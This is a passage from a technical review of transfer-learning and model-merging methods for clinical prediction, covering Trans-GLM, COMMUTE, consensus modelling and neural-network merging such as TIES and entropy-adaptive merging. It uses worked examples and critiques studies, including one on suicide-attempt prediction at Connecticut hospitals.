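The second penalty grows as coefficients move away from the shared model, so the correction changes a coefficient only when the local evidence is strong enough. In a linear regression with uncorrelated, standardised inputs, the correction has an exact form based on the difference between the local estimate and the shared coefficient. If the difference is smaller than λ₂ in absolute value, the correction is zero. Otherwise, the correction is the difference shrunk towards zero by λ₂.

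Suppose the shared coefficient for lactate is 0.36 and λ₂ is 0.10. If a fit to local patients alone gives 0.42, the difference of 0.06 is less than λ₂, so the coefficient stays at 0.36. If the fit gives 0.80, the difference is 0.44, the penalty reduces the correction to 0.34, and the final coefficient is 0.70. Tian and Feng call this the debiasing step, but it leaves a little bias because the penalty shrinks each correction.

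The hospital therefore only has to find the few coefficients that differ clearly from the shared ones, rather than estimate every coefficient from its own data. The penalty needed to keep out chance differences, λ₂, hardly grows with the number of inputs. In theory, it should be of the order of √(log p / n₀), where p is the number of inputs. With 1,000 patients, this is 0.079 for 500 inputs and 0.083 for 1,000 inputs.

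λ₂ sets the strength of the penalty, which controls the trade-off between bias and noise. Without the penalty, the correction would move every coefficient to the local estimate, and the sources would contribute nothing. A very large penalty would leave the shared model unchanged.

The method works if the total gap between the hospitals is small. Yin and colleagues give the error bound for Trans-GLM, up to a constant factor, as

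√(s log p / (n_A + n₀)) + min[(log p / n₀)^¼ √d, d]

Here s is the number of inputs that matter and n_A is the number of patients at the chosen sources. The total gap d is the sum of the absolute differences between the target's coefficients and those of the source that differs most. The usual bound for a local lasso model is √(s log p / n₀).

If 20 of 500 inputs matter and there are 1,000 local and 20,000 source patients, the local bound is 0.35. The Trans-GLM bound is 0.20 if d is 0.2 and 0.36 if d is 1, so the advantage disappears as the gap grows. Because the constants are unknown, only this pattern is informative, not the exact value of d at which the advantage disappears. The bound also depends on the number of patients, while a hospital with a rare outcome gets most of its information from its few cases.

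The gap can consist of a few large differences or many tiny ones. If hundreds of coefficients differ moderately, the correction will miss most of them. The inputs must also vary together in broadly similar ways at each hospital. Otherwise, the pooled fit can be far from the target even if every source is close to it.

The same method can share information across diseases instead of hospitals. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) fits one model to intensive-care patients with all diagnoses and then learns a lasso correction for each diagnosis group.

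### Correcting in two stages with clusters

Trans-GLM treats all the sources it keeps alike. Yin and colleagues developed a clustered version, Trans-GLMC, for cases where some of these sources resemble the target much more than others do. It writes the target's coefficients as a sum of three parts:

target coefficients = shared coefficients + cluster offset + target offset

The method first estimates the shared coefficients from all the chosen sources and the target. It then estimates the cluster offset from the target and the sources in its cluster, and finally the target offset from the target's patients alone. Each estimate has its own lasso penalty. Each stage uses fewer patients, but the difference left to estimate should also be smaller.

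To find the clusters, the researchers fit a separate lasso model at each hospital and measure the distance between two hospitals as the sum of the absolute differences between their coefficients. HDBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, then groups hospitals with similar coefficients without needing the number of groups in advance. The method repeats the Trans-GLM test, using the target's cluster as the target and each other cluster as a single source, and merges the clusters that help.

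The clustered version has a lower error bound than Trans-GLM if the target has a large, close cluster. Otherwise the two bounds match up to a constant factor, so the clustered version can still do somewhat worse in practice.

Yin and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data from a target and 20 sources, each with 150 patients and 150 inputs, of which 20 mattered at the target. Some sources were in the target's group, with coefficients that differed from the target's by a total of about 1. The other sources' coefficients differed by about 10 more. The table gives the summed squared error of the coefficients. A model with every coefficient set to zero would have an error of 20.

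| Sources in the target's group | Local model | Trans-GLM | Q-aggregation | Clustered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.95 | 11.77 | 12.54 | 11.77 |
| 4 | 12.95 | 10.10 | 9.97 | 8.77 |
| 10 | 13.10 | 8.69 | 8.13 | 6.78 |
| 20 | 12.90 | 5.28 | 6.72 | 4.50 |

The clustered version did best wherever the target had similar sources. In the last row, all 20 sources belong to the target's group, so there is only one cluster and, according to the paper, the clustered version should be identical to Trans-GLM. It still scored 4.50 against Trans-GLM's 5.28. The clustering step may have found subgroups that were not there, and the extra round of fitting may itself reduce error by undoing some of the first lasso's shrinkage. These effects may also explain some of its lead in the other rows.

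### Averaging candidate models with Q-aggregation

Q-aggregation avoids a single decision about which sources to use. Like Trans-MAI, described earlier, it fits a series of models that starts with the target alone and adds one source at a time, but it ranks the sources by cross-validated loss instead of distance. It fits all of these on half of the target patients, with the Trans-GLM correction, and uses the other half to choose the shares θ. The final model is a merge of the candidates:

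β̂ = θ₀β̂₀ + θ₁β̂₁ + … + θ_Lβ̂_L

The shares can't be negative and must sum to one. They minimise

loss of the merged model + Σ θₗ × (loss of candidate l) + (λ/n₀) Σ θₗ log θₗ

The middle term penalizes poor candidates, as in Trans-MAI. The last term is smallest when all shares are equal, so it keeps the method from giving one candidate the entire share because of a few lucky predictions. The local model is one of the candidates, so the method can fall back on it if no source helps.

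Splitting the target patients leaves fewer for learning each correction. In the simulation with 20 good sources, Q-aggregation had a larger error than Trans-GLM (6.72 against 5.28), probably because it learned each correction from only 75 patients and gave some weight to candidates that used few sources.

Yin and colleagues also tried weighting the sources directly by their distance from the target. In one version, each source's weight falls with a power of the distance, and in the other, sources beyond a certain distance get no weight.

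### Suicide attempts at 27 Connecticut hospitals

The researchers applied all these methods to 636,758 patients aged 18 to 64 who visited one of 27 Connecticut hospitals in 2016. The models predicted which of them would attempt suicide in 2017, based on age, sex, race and ethnicity, insurance, and diagnoses recorded since 2012. The hospitals had between 12 and 362 patients who attempted suicide, with a median of 65. The researchers treated each hospital in turn as the target, using a random 80% of its patients for training and the other 20% for testing. They repeated the split ten times and averaged the results.

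| Method | Median AUROC | Lowest hospital | Highest hospital | Median sensitivity at 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model | 0.753 | 0.442 | 0.851 | 45.0% |
| Trans-GLM | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.852 | 50.5% |
| Q-aggregation | 0.795 | 0.596 | 0.852 | 51.7% |
| Clustered version | 0.796 | 0.568 | 0.864 | 52.6% |

The clustered version beat the local model at 25 of the 27 hospitals and Trans-GLM at 21. The two methods that weighted sources by distance had median AUROCs of 0.777 and 0.771, slightly below plain Trans-GLM.

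Most of the gain went to hospitals with few cases. The highest scores barely changed, and at a hospital with 325 attempts the local model was slightly better than the clustered one (AUROC 0.850 against 0.845). At the smallest hospital (15 attempts among 5,129 patients), the AUROC rose from 0.442 to 0.759. At the hospital with the lowest rate of attempts (13 among 17,339 patients), where the local model had given every patient the same risk, it rose from 0.500 to 0.568. Yin and colleagues consider 0.568 too low for clinical use and say the method's role at such hospitals is to stabilise the estimates. Each test at these two hospitals included only about three attempts, so the scores are very uncertain.

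Even at a typical hospital, the models would raise many false alarms. With the median numbers of patients (19,395) and attempts (65), an alarm set to 90% specificity would flag about 1,930 patients who do not attempt suicide. It would catch about 34 of those who do, compared with 29 for the local model.

The clustered version and Q-aggregation have almost the same median, but the clustered version tended to score higher at hospitals with more attempts and Q-aggregation at those with fewer. Among the 12 hospitals with 70 or more attempts, the clustered version scored higher at ten, Q-aggregation at one, and they tied at one. Among the 15 with fewer, Q-aggregation scored higher at ten and the clustered version at five.

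The distance measure may explain this, because it compares coefficients that each hospital estimated alone, and these are unreliable when there are few cases. If lasso removes every coefficient from a hospital's model, as it did at the hospital with 13 attempts, the distance to any other hospital is the sum of the other's absolute coefficients. Its nearest neighbours will then be hospitals whose models are nearly empty, whether or not their patients face similar risks. Q-aggregation uses held-out losses, which are also noisy but do not have this problem. The differences between the two methods are small compared with the variation between splits, so the pattern is only suggestive.

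The main risk factors were the same across the fitted models. A previous suicide attempt or self-harm raised the predicted risk at all 27 hospitals, with a coefficient that ranged from 0.40 to 1.64 and averaged 0.83. Bipolar disorder, depressive episodes and alcohol-related disorders also raised it at every hospital. A shared model can learn such factors well because their effects have the same direction everywhere and differ only in size.

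One hospital was different. It borrowed from only two sources, and its model gave anxiety disorders a negative coefficient.

Yin and colleagues also mapped which hospitals borrowed from which and found two communities. One was mostly in central, northern and eastern Connecticut, and the other was centred on the southwestern coast, where attempts were rarer. The state's two largest health systems each had hospitals in both, so a hospital that borrowed only within its own system would have missed some useful sources.

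The study is limited as evidence for merging. All its transfer methods need patient records from every source hospital, and Yin and colleagues leave a federated version to future work. The training and test patients come from the same year, so the results don't show how well a hospital's model would predict the next year's attempts. The performance measures exclude calibration, although Yin and colleagues say that clinical usefulness depends on calibration at each hospital. The paper describes choosing diagnosis codes by their association with suicide attempts before it describes splitting the patients into training and test sets. If the researchers worked in that order, the test outcomes helped choose the inputs, which would slightly inflate every method's results.

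The comparison also lacks the two simplest baselines, a model from one source hospital and a model trained on all the records without correction. The paper argues that plain pooling would blur differences between hospitals but doesn't test this. The gain over local models might therefore come mostly from having more patients rather than from the corrections.

*A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (2026) makes the missing comparison for models that predict the time until an event. In simulations with groups of similar sites, its multi-site method prioritized models from sites that resembled the target. With a small target sample, it outperformed a learner trained on pooled data when sites differed moderately or greatly. It did not improve on pooling when there was no target data, which supports the idea that doing better than pooling requires data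 from local patients. The Connecticut hospitals may not differ enough for the method to outperform pooling, since they are in one state and contribute to a single database with common diagnosis codes.

### COMMUTE, which needs only the sources' parameters

COMMUTE makes the correction before it combines the models, so the source hospitals can keep their records. Gu, Lee and Duan (2022), in *COMMUTE*, have each hospital train a model locally and send its parameters to the target once. The target then uses its own patients to learn a calibration term for each source model. With a lasso penalty, this term is the Trans-GLM correction applied to one source at a time:

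δ̂ₖ = the δ that minimises: average loss of ŵₖ + δ on the target patients + λₖ‖δ‖₁

Here ŵₖ denotes the parameters from source k. COMMUTE also allows other penalties, all based on the distance between the source and calibrated models.

COMMUTE combines the calibrated models by using them to generate synthetic patients. Suppose the source is the invented hospital A, whose model has an intercept of −2.0 and coefficients of 0.40 for age and 0.30 for lactate, and the calibration term raises the lactate coefficient to 0.40. A synthetic 70-year-old with a lactate of 4 has log-odds of death of −2.0 + 0.40 + 1.60 = 0, which is a risk of 50%, so the patient's outcome is assigned at random with a 50% chance of death. The target hospital generates many such patients from each source model and trains its final model on them together with its real patients. If some source hospitals can share their records,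 COMMUTE uses those patients, after calibration, instead of synthetic ones.

The synthetic patients contain no information beyond the calibrated parameters. They pull the final model towards each source, and a source with 10,000 synthetic patients pulls about ten times as hard as one with 1,000. The number of synthetic patients therefore acts as a mixing coefficient, and the hospital should ideally set it by the source's precision.

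Calibrating each source separately helps when the sources are wrong in different ways. If one hospital's coefficient for lactate is far too small because of a unit error, its calibration term can fix that without changing the other sources. In Trans-GLM, the error would first spread into the shared model. However, the separate calibration terms are all estimated from the same few target patients. An unusual patient shifts them all in the same direction, so combining the sources does not average out this part of the error.

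Gu, Taylor and Mukherjee's *A synthetic data integration framework to leverage external summary-level information* (2021) describes an earlier method that can use either an outside model's coefficients or its predictions. Predictions alone could be enough when a vendor won't reveal its model's parameters.

Gu, Lee and Duan tested COMMUTE on extreme obesity, using data from eMERGE, a US network that links electronic health records to genetic data. COMMUTE had an AUROC of about 0.80, and the benchmark methods had between 0.51 and 0.70. The simulations compared COMMUTE with models trained in a single population and with methods that ignore differences between populations, and the obesity benchmarks were probably of the same kinds. An AUROC of 0.51 is barely better than guessing, so COMMUTE's lead of about 0.10 over the best benchmark is more informative than the range.

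*Targeting underrepresented populations in precision medicine* (2023) tested a related method, FETA, in the same network. FETA predicted extreme obesity from genetic data better than models trained on target data only, on source data only, or on all the data without adjustment.

The preprint *Targeting Underrepresented Populations in Precision Medicine* (2021) compares these methods in simulations where each of five sites had 400 people from the target population and 2,000 from a source population. The source-only model got worse as the two populations became more different. The unadjusted combined model always did better than the source-only model, and FETA did better than both after one round of communication, most clearly when the populations differed moderately or greatly.

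COMMUTE still needs enough local patients to learn its calibration terms. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied whether smaller hospitals have enough patients even to recalibrate a model. They used readmission data from two rural hospitals and an urban academic centre, and simulations with intensive-care data. They concluded that adding synthetic patients can help. These patients supplement a hospital's own records, whereas COMMUTE's synthetic patients carry information from other hospitals.

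### Consensus modelling for small health systems

A correction learned from few patients can also pick up local habits that have nothing to do with illness. For example, a hospital might order a certain test only when a surgeon already suspects an infection, so the order predicts infection. The model looks accurate until the hospital changes its ordering rules. Tourani, Murphree and colleagues (2024) call such a model over-specific in *Consensus modeling* and consider it unsafe because these habits can change suddenly.

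They see this risk in ordinary transfer learning, where a small hospital updates a large hospital's model on its own patients. Among the alternatives, a vendor's model may be too general, and a small hospital contributes so little data to a research network that the joint model hardly reflects its patients.

In consensus modelling, the small hospital refines the large hospital's model, and the large hospital helps to keep the changes from becoming too specific to the small one. They repeat this over several rounds without exchanging patient records. The lasso penalty in Trans-GLM also limits local changes, but only according to the strength of the local evidence. A change that reflects a strong local habit would therefore be kept, even though it could fail at the large hospital.

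The researchers tested the approach on complications after surgery in two health systems, one with 9,044 patients and the other with about 38,000. About 1% had the outcome, so the smaller system had roughly 90 cases. In the first version of the study, *Consensus Modeling* (2020), the consensus model and ordinary transfer learning both had an AUROC of 0.71 at the smaller system. At the larger system, the consensus model had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.65 for transfer learning. The 2024 study added a simulation with different numbers of local patients and compared all the options. Consensus modelling was the least over-specific and had the best combined performance across the two sites.

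The small hospital therefore gained no accuracy on its current patients, and the large hospital already had a good model. The benefit for the small hospital is indirect, because a model that works in both places probably relies less on local habits and so may hold up better when those habits change. Neither AUROC measures this, and testing the model on the small hospital's later patients would be more direct.

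The method could also reject a real difference. In the donepezil example, a large coefficient is correct for a clinic that prescribes the drug late, but it would predict badly at a large hospital that prescribes early. Consensus modelling suits a small hospital whose patients have much the same risks as the large hospital's. Where there is true concept shift, a correction that depends only on local patients is better, if the hospital has enough cases to learn it.

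## Merging neural networks after training

A neural network has too many parameters for a hospital to correct one at a time, as it can in a regression, so most merging methods instead change how the source models are combined. These methods all need the networks to have the same architecture, and nearly all need them to start training from the same pretrained weights.

| Method | How it combines the models | What it needs besides the parameters |
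|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Equal shares | Nothing |
| Greedy averaging | Equal shares for the models that pass a test | Labelled target patients |
| Fisher merging | A share for each parameter, larger where predictions depend on it more | The source's training inputs |
| Task arithmetic | Adds the models' changes to the shared start | The start model |
| TIES | The same, after removing small and conflicting changes | The start model |
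| Entropy-adaptive merging | New shares for each batch, larger for confident models | Unlabelled target patients |
| MedMerge | A learned share for each group of parameters | Labelled target patients |
| MAP | Tests combinations at every site and shows the trade-offs | Labelled patients at every site |

Only entropy-adaptive merging is recent (February 2026). The first five methods date from 2021 to 2023, and newer studies use them mainly as baselines.

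### Plain and greedy averaging

In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned 72 copies of CLIP, an image network pretrained on captioned pictures, to classify ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in training settings such as the learning rate. A "uniform soup" averages the weights of all the copies.

A "greedy soup" starts with the model that scores best on held-out data. It then tries adding the others from best to worst, and keeps each one only if the averaged model's accuracy does not fall. A bad model can therefore be left out. The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet and on five other sets of pictures with different styles or sources.

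| Model | ImageNet | Five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single copy | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup (5 copies) | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The soups helped most on the shifted sets, which is encouraging for a hospital whose patients differ from the source's. But all 72 copies had trained on the same photographs, so they differed far less than models from different hospitals would. The greedy rule also used more than 25,000 images, about 2% of the ImageNet training set, to decide which copies to keep. A hospital with a few dozen cases would make many of those decisions by chance.

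Wortsman and colleagues also worked out when averaging parameters should do better than averaging predictions. For two models with shares α and 1 − α, approximately,

loss of the soup − loss of the ensemble ≈ ½α(1 − α) × (D − C)

Two quantities, C and D, determine whether it is better to average two models' weights (a soup) or their outputs (an ensemble). C is the curvature of the loss along the line between the models, and is large when they sit on opposite sides of one valley in the loss. D measures how much the two models' outputs differ, counting differences most where the soup is unsure. The soup does better than the ensemble when C is larger than D. Models trained at hospitals with different patients will tend to disagree more, which raises D and favours the ensemble.

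Soups also did not improve calibration the way ensembles do, so a hospital should expect to recalibrate an averaged model.

### Fisher merging

Plain averaging treats every parameter in every model as equally certain, as Matena and Raffel (2021) point out in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*. Their method gives each parameter its own share, based on its Fisher information:

merged θⱼ = Σ λᵢFᵢⱼθᵢⱼ / Σ λᵢFᵢⱼ

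The merged value of parameter j is an average of its values in the source models, with model i weighted by λᵢFᵢⱼ. The Fisher value Fᵢⱼ is the average squared slope of the log-probability of an outcome with respect to that parameter, so it is large if a small change in the parameter would alter the model's predictions a lot. λᵢ is the overall weight given to model i. If a parameter is 0.40 at hospital A with a Fisher value of 9, and 0.10 at hospital B with a Fisher value of 1, the merged value with equal λ is 0.37, compared with a plain average of 0.25.

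This applies the precision rule from the regression case to each parameter separately, ignoring how parameters depend on one another, because the full table of their relations would be too large to store. Unlike the precision in the regression case, F is an average over patients, so a hospital with 10,000 patients gets no more weight than one with 100 unless λ accounts for the difference.

For each of three text tasks, Matena and Raffel merged five language models that other people had fine-tuned from one pretrained model. Fisher merging beat plain averaging on all three tasks and came close to an ensemble. Calculating the Fisher information, F, takes about as much computing as training on the same number of examples. It also uses the source's training data, so a source hospital that has published only its parameters would have to do the calculation itself. The target site could estimate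 F from its own patients, but that would show which parameters matter for those patients, not how well the source had learned them.

### Adding up differences from a shared start

Task arithmetic works with what fine-tuning changed. Each model's "task vector" is its parameters minus those of the pretrained start, and the merged model is

θ_merged = θ_start + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_K), where τₖ = θₖ − θ_start

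A source model's task vector is its weights minus those of the start model. Adding λ times each task vector to the start model gives a weighted average in which each source has a share of λ and the start model has the rest. With three sources, λ = 1/3 gives the plain average. With λ = 0.4, the start model's share is −0.2, so the merged model is further from the start model than the plain average is. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) reported that adding several task vectors gives one model that does well on all the tasks.

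The changes can also cancel or dilute one another. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, deal with this in three steps:

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest changes (the top 20% in their standard recipe) and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each parameter, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. Merge: average only the changes with that sign, multiply by λ and add the result to the start model.

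Suppose fine-tuning at three hospitals changed one parameter by +0.30, +0.10 and −0.25, and TIES trims none of these changes. Their total is positive (+0.15), so TIES averages only the two positive changes and gets +0.20. The plain average of all three is +0.05.

TIES assumes that weight changes with opposite signs interfere with each other. That is reasonable for models that learned unrelated tasks, as in most of Yadav and colleagues' tests. But when models predict the same outcome at different hospitals, opposite signs may reflect concept shift, and the new hospital could resemble the one whose changes TIES leaves out.

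Even in the paper that introduced it, TIES lost much of what the separate models had learned. With a common image network, the separate fine-tuned models averaged 90.5% accuracy on their own tasks. When labelled data was used for tuning, the merged models scored 73.6% with TIES, 70.1% with task arithmetic and 68.3% with Fisher merging. Plain averaging, which needs no tuning, scored 65.8%.

### How layers drift apart

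*The Mean is the Mirage* (Ambekar, Nasirigerdeh et al., 2026) examines which parts of a network stop matching when each model trains at a different site. Each network has an encoder, which turns an image into features, and a classification head, a single layer that turns those features into class probabilities. The encoders all started from the same ImageNet parameters, but the heads started from scratch.

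They treated each layer's parameters as one long vector and measured the angle between the vectors of two models. The angles were small in the early layers, grew with depth and jumped at the head, where some pairs were more than 80 degrees apart. The length of the average of two equally long vectors depends on the angle t between them:

length of average = cos(t/2) × original length

| Angle | Length lost by averaging |
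|---|---|
| 10° | 0.4% |
| 60° | 13% |
| 80° | 23% |
| 90° | 29% |
| 120° | 50% |

With more models the loss can be greater. Three equally long vectors at right angles to one another lose 42%.

Ambekar and colleagues conclude that averaging weakens the head's signal and that the head needs its own shares. The smaller size of the averaged head's parameters matters less for accuracy than this conclusion suggests. If they all shrink by the same factor, each prediction becomes less confident, but the most likely class stays the same. For a fixed set of features, averaging two heads is the same as averaging their outputs before the conversion to probabilities, just as it is for logistic regressions. The bigger problem is probably that the merged encoder produces features that neither head was trained on, since each head was trained with its own encoder.

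The large angles at the head may also have little to do with differences between sites. Long vectors with random starting values are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so two heads trained from scratch at the same hospital might have nearly as large an angle between them. Hospitals could reduce the problem by starting from the same head. The measurements also come from photographs, cartoons and sketches (the PACS dataset), not medical images.

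Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging helped more when the angle was wider, which seems to contradict this, but they measured the angle between the changes made by fine-tuning, not between the whole parameter vectors. Fine-tuning can change two models in completely different directions and still leave their whole parameter vectors almost parallel. If it moves a layer's weight vector by 2% of its length, the vector turns by at most about one degree.

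### Entropy-adaptive merging

The method of Ambekar and colleagues builds a new merged model for each batch of target images, without outcomes or further training. It gives more weight to models that are confident about the batch. It measures confidence by entropy, which is −Σ p log p over the classes. Entropy is zero when a model puts all the probability on one class and highest when all classes are equally likely. The steps are:

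1. Run every source model on the batch, for example 32 images, and calculate each model's average entropy E.
2. Set the encoder shares in proportion to 1/E, so that they sum to one.
3. Choose a lead model for the head, the one with the highest (1/E) × (1 + consistency). Consistency is high if the model's predictions barely change when the images are altered in ways that do not affect the diagnosis.
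4. Set the head shares in proportion to exp(−τ × |E − E_lead|), so that models with an entropy close to the lead model's get more weight. A larger τ concentrates the shares on fewer models.
5. Smooth the shares with those from earlier batches, merge the encoders and heads, and use the merged model to predict the batch.

Suppose three hospitals have each trained a model to tell tumours from normal tissue. On one batch, model A typically gives its most likely class a probability of 95%, model B 86% and model C 71%. This example uses invented consistency values, sets τ to 5 and leaves out the smoothing.

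| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy E | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1/E | 5.00 | 2.50 | 1.67 |
| Encoder share | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| Consistency | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| (1/E) × (1 + consistency) | 9.5 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Head share | 67% | 24% | 9% |

Model A has the largest share, and its share is larger in the head than in the encoder. This difference depends on τ. With τ = 1, the head shares are 40%, 33% and 27%, which are more even than the encoder shares, whereas the method is meant to make them less even.

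The method needs more computation than a merged model usually does. All the source models have to run on each batch before the merged model can, so with three source models it takes at least four runs per batch, while an ensemble takes three. The merged model also keeps changing from batch to batch, so the prediction for a patient depends on which other patients are in the batch, and a hospital would be testing a procedure rather than a fixed model.

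### Results on five sets of medical images

Ambekar and colleagues divided each image set into groups. They left out one group, trained a separate model on each of the others, merged these models and tested the result on the group left out, repeating this for every group. The table gives average accuracy in percent for two versions of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. The first figure is for ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches, and the second is for ViT-B/16, which uses smaller ones.

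| Image set | What separates the groups | Plain average | Fisher merging | Ensemble | Entropy-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDog (dividing cells) | Tumour type | 89.65 / 89.07 | 88.32 / 88.80 | 89.24 / 89.22 | 89.70 / 91.00 |
| Organs (CT slices) | Direction of the slice | 66.93 / 71.26 | 65.30 / 68.83 | 69.87 / 73.71 | 70.21 / 74.60 |
| Histopantum (tissue) | Cancer type | 89.48 / 89.48 | 91.60 / 89.55 | 92.16 / 89.87 | 93.92 / 91.00 |
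| ISIC (skin) | Hair, rulers and other artefacts | 85.60 / 85.82 | 84.80 / 84.90 | 86.89 / 86.24 | 87.10 / 86.60 |
| Messidor (retina) | Medical centre | 49.50 / 52.81 | 51.75 / 55.40 | 49.75 / 54.58 | 52.33 / 55.73 |

Entropy-adaptive merging scored highest in all ten comparisons. It beat plain averaging by 0.05 to 4.4 percentage points and the ensemble by 0.2 to 2.6. Its lead over the ensemble was under one point in half of the comparisons. The table of results has no confidence intervals.

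Only Messidor resembles the new-hospital problem, because its groups are three medical centres. Each Messidor test merged models from two centres and used the third as the target. The method beat Fisher merging by 0.58 and 0.33 points, or about seven and four images out of 1,200. All the methods did poorly at the task, which is to grade diabetic eye disease on a four-point scale.

Plain averaging lost some accuracy but stayed within about 3.5 points of the ensemble in every medical comparison, and once scored slightly above it. Starting from the same ImageNet weights probably kept the encoders compatible enough to average.

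The more elaborate older methods were no more reliable. Fisher merging beat the plain average in four of the ten comparisons, and task arithmetic and TIES each beat it in five. TIES may have been at a disadvantage, because Ambekar and colleagues multiplied its merged change by 0.3, while Yadav and colleagues' standard recipe uses 1.

The largest gap is that neither the main results nor the appendix shows how any source model did alone on the left-out group. A hospital therefore can't tell from this study whether merging is better than using the best source model.

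To find where the gain comes from, the researchers ran a separate test with very uneven batches, in which most images belonged to one class. On the organ images, entropy shares alone reached 69.8%, separate head shares alone reached 67.8%, and both together reached 70.7%. On the photographs and drawings of PACS, the same three reached 85.2%, 84.3% and 87.3%. Giving the head its own shares added 0.9 points on the organ images and 2.1 on PACS, a modest effect given how much the heads differed.

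### When a model is confident and wrong

Entropy measures how confident a model is, not whether it is right. Suppose model C's log-odds in the example were all doubled. Its classifications would not change, but a typical probability would rise from 71% to 86%, its entropy would fall from 0.60 to 0.41, and its encoder share would rise from 18% to 25%. Weighting by entropy therefore favors overconfident models over a well-calibrated model that is rightly unsure about an unfamiliar scanner. Entropy also can't reveal concept shift, because detecting it requires local outcomes. Ambekar and colleagues list reliance on entropy under severe shift as a limitation and suggest adding more consistency checks.

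Imam, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T3*, looked at what happens when two models are both confident but disagree. They merged a general CLIP model with an "expert" version fine-tuned on one set of medical images. An earlier method compared the two models' entropies, which look the same whether confident models agree or not. T3 uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead:

I = H(average of the two predictions) − average of the two entropies

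H is entropy. If both models give the same prediction, I is zero. If each is nearly certain of a different class, I is close to its maximum of log 2, or 0.69. The expert's share rises with I, and T3 adds or subtracts 0.5 if one of the models is extremely confident. This rule assumes that the expert is usually right when the models disagree, which is doubtful at a hospital unlike the one where it was trained.

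Imam and colleagues did report results for both single models. The table gives average accuracy in percent over three shifted test sets: one from a different dataset, one with added noise and one with digital distortions such as pixelation. The T3 column is for the version that sets one share per batch.

| Images | General model | Expert model | Plain average | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 13.31 | 61.23 | 15.40 | 61.36 |
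| Breast | 54.72 | 68.63 | 63.70 | 68.94 |
| Retina (photographs) | 55.09 | 43.60 | 55.36 | 55.78 |
| Retina (OCT scans) | 29.10 | 46.60 | 32.82 | 46.61 |

T3 beat the better of the two single models by 0.01 to 0.69 points. It helped mostly by avoiding the worse model without using any labels, as on the retinal photographs, where the expert did badly. Plain averaging scored far below the expert on the other three image types.

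T3 probably matched the expert on blood cells because of the extra 0.5 for extreme confidence, rather than the divergence. The divergence formula, as it appears in the paper, keeps the expert's share between 50% and 67%, and an even blend scored only 15% on blood cells, so T3 must have relied almost entirely on the expert. The 0.5 adjustment depends on entropy, so T3 may still favour a model that gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

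### A learned share for each kernel

A hospital with labelled images can learn the shares instead of inferring them from confidence. Almakky, Sanjeev and colleagues (2024), in *MedMerge*, do this for convolutional networks, which scan an image with many small filters called kernels. Each kernel gets its own share:

merged kernelⱼ = wⱼ × kernelⱼ of model 1 + (1 − wⱼ) × kernelⱼ of model 2

All the shares start at 0.5. In the first stage, the researchers freeze both sets of kernels and train the shares and a new classification head on labelled target images. They also train the batch normalisation layers, which start as the average of the two models' layers. In the second stage, they merge the kernels using the learned shares and fine-tune the whole network.

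MedMerge was tested on skin lesions (ISIC-2019), diabetic eye disease (APTOS) and pneumonia on chest X-rays (RSNA). One source network was always trained on ImageNet, and the other on a second set of images of the same kind as the target images. For the baselines, each source was fine-tuned alone in two ways, either fully from the start or after first training a new head. The table compares MedMerge with the best of these four baselines, chosen separately for each measure.

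| Network | Target images | F1, best single source | F1, MedMerge | Accuracy, best single source | Accuracy, MedMerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Skin | 0.705 | 0.714 | 0.821 | 0.814 |
| DenseNet-121 | Eye | 0.687 | 0.713 | 0.834 | 0.842 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest | 0.946 | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.950 |
| ResNet-50 | Skin | 0.664 | 0.709 | 0.803 | 0.821 |
| ResNet-50 | Eye | 0.706 | 0.710 | 0.853 | 0.850 |
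| ResNet-50 | Chest | 0.948 | 0.942 | 0.951 | 0.945 |

MedMerge had a better F1 score than the best of four baselines in five of six cases, and better accuracy in three. Choosing the best baseline by test score slightly favours the baselines. Still, some of the gains are tiny. The eye test set had about 400 images, so the accuracy gain of 0.008 there means about three more images classified correctly, and the tables give no confidence intervals.

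The learned shares were fairly even in the early layers and leaned towards one source in the later ones, which fits the finding that deeper layers drift apart. For skin and eye images, they favoured the source trained on similar medical images. For chest X-rays, they favoured ImageNet, which was also the better single source when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network at once. Giving each parameter its own share did no better than using one share per kernel.

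The experiments are weaker evidence for merging hospitals' models than the results might suggest. Almakky and colleagues present MedMerge as a way to merge networks that started from different weights, but their medical source networks had started from ImageNet weights, so the kernels probably still corresponded. No test merged models from two medical sources. The target sites also had plenty of labelled images, from about 3,200 for training in the eye task to about 15,000 in the skin task. A hospital with a few hundred images would have to learn all the kernel shares and then fine-tune on the same patients, which risks overfitting.

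### Choosing from the trade-offs

The best combination of weights for one hospital may be poor for another. *MAP* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looks for the whole range of sensible compromises instead of one merged model. A combination belongs to this range, called the Pareto front, if no other is at least as good at every hospital and better at one. Suppose one combination has an accuracy of 80% at hospital A and 70% at B, another has 77% and 76%, and a third has 76% and 74%. The second is better than the third at both hospitals, so only the first two are on the front.

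Finding the front by testing every combination would take too long. MAP tests a few dozen and fits a curved surface to the scores at each site. For two source models with scaling factors c₁ and c₂, the surface is

score ≈ e + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + ½(a₁₁c₁² + 2a₁₂c₁c₂ + a₂₂c₂²)

The quadratic approximation has six unknown coefficients for two source models, ten for three and 45 for eight. A search algorithm then finds the best trade-offs on the fitted surfaces without building any more merged models. The approximation relies on fine-tuning having changed the network only slightly. In Li and colleagues' main example, the changes were 1% to 2% of the size of the original parameters.

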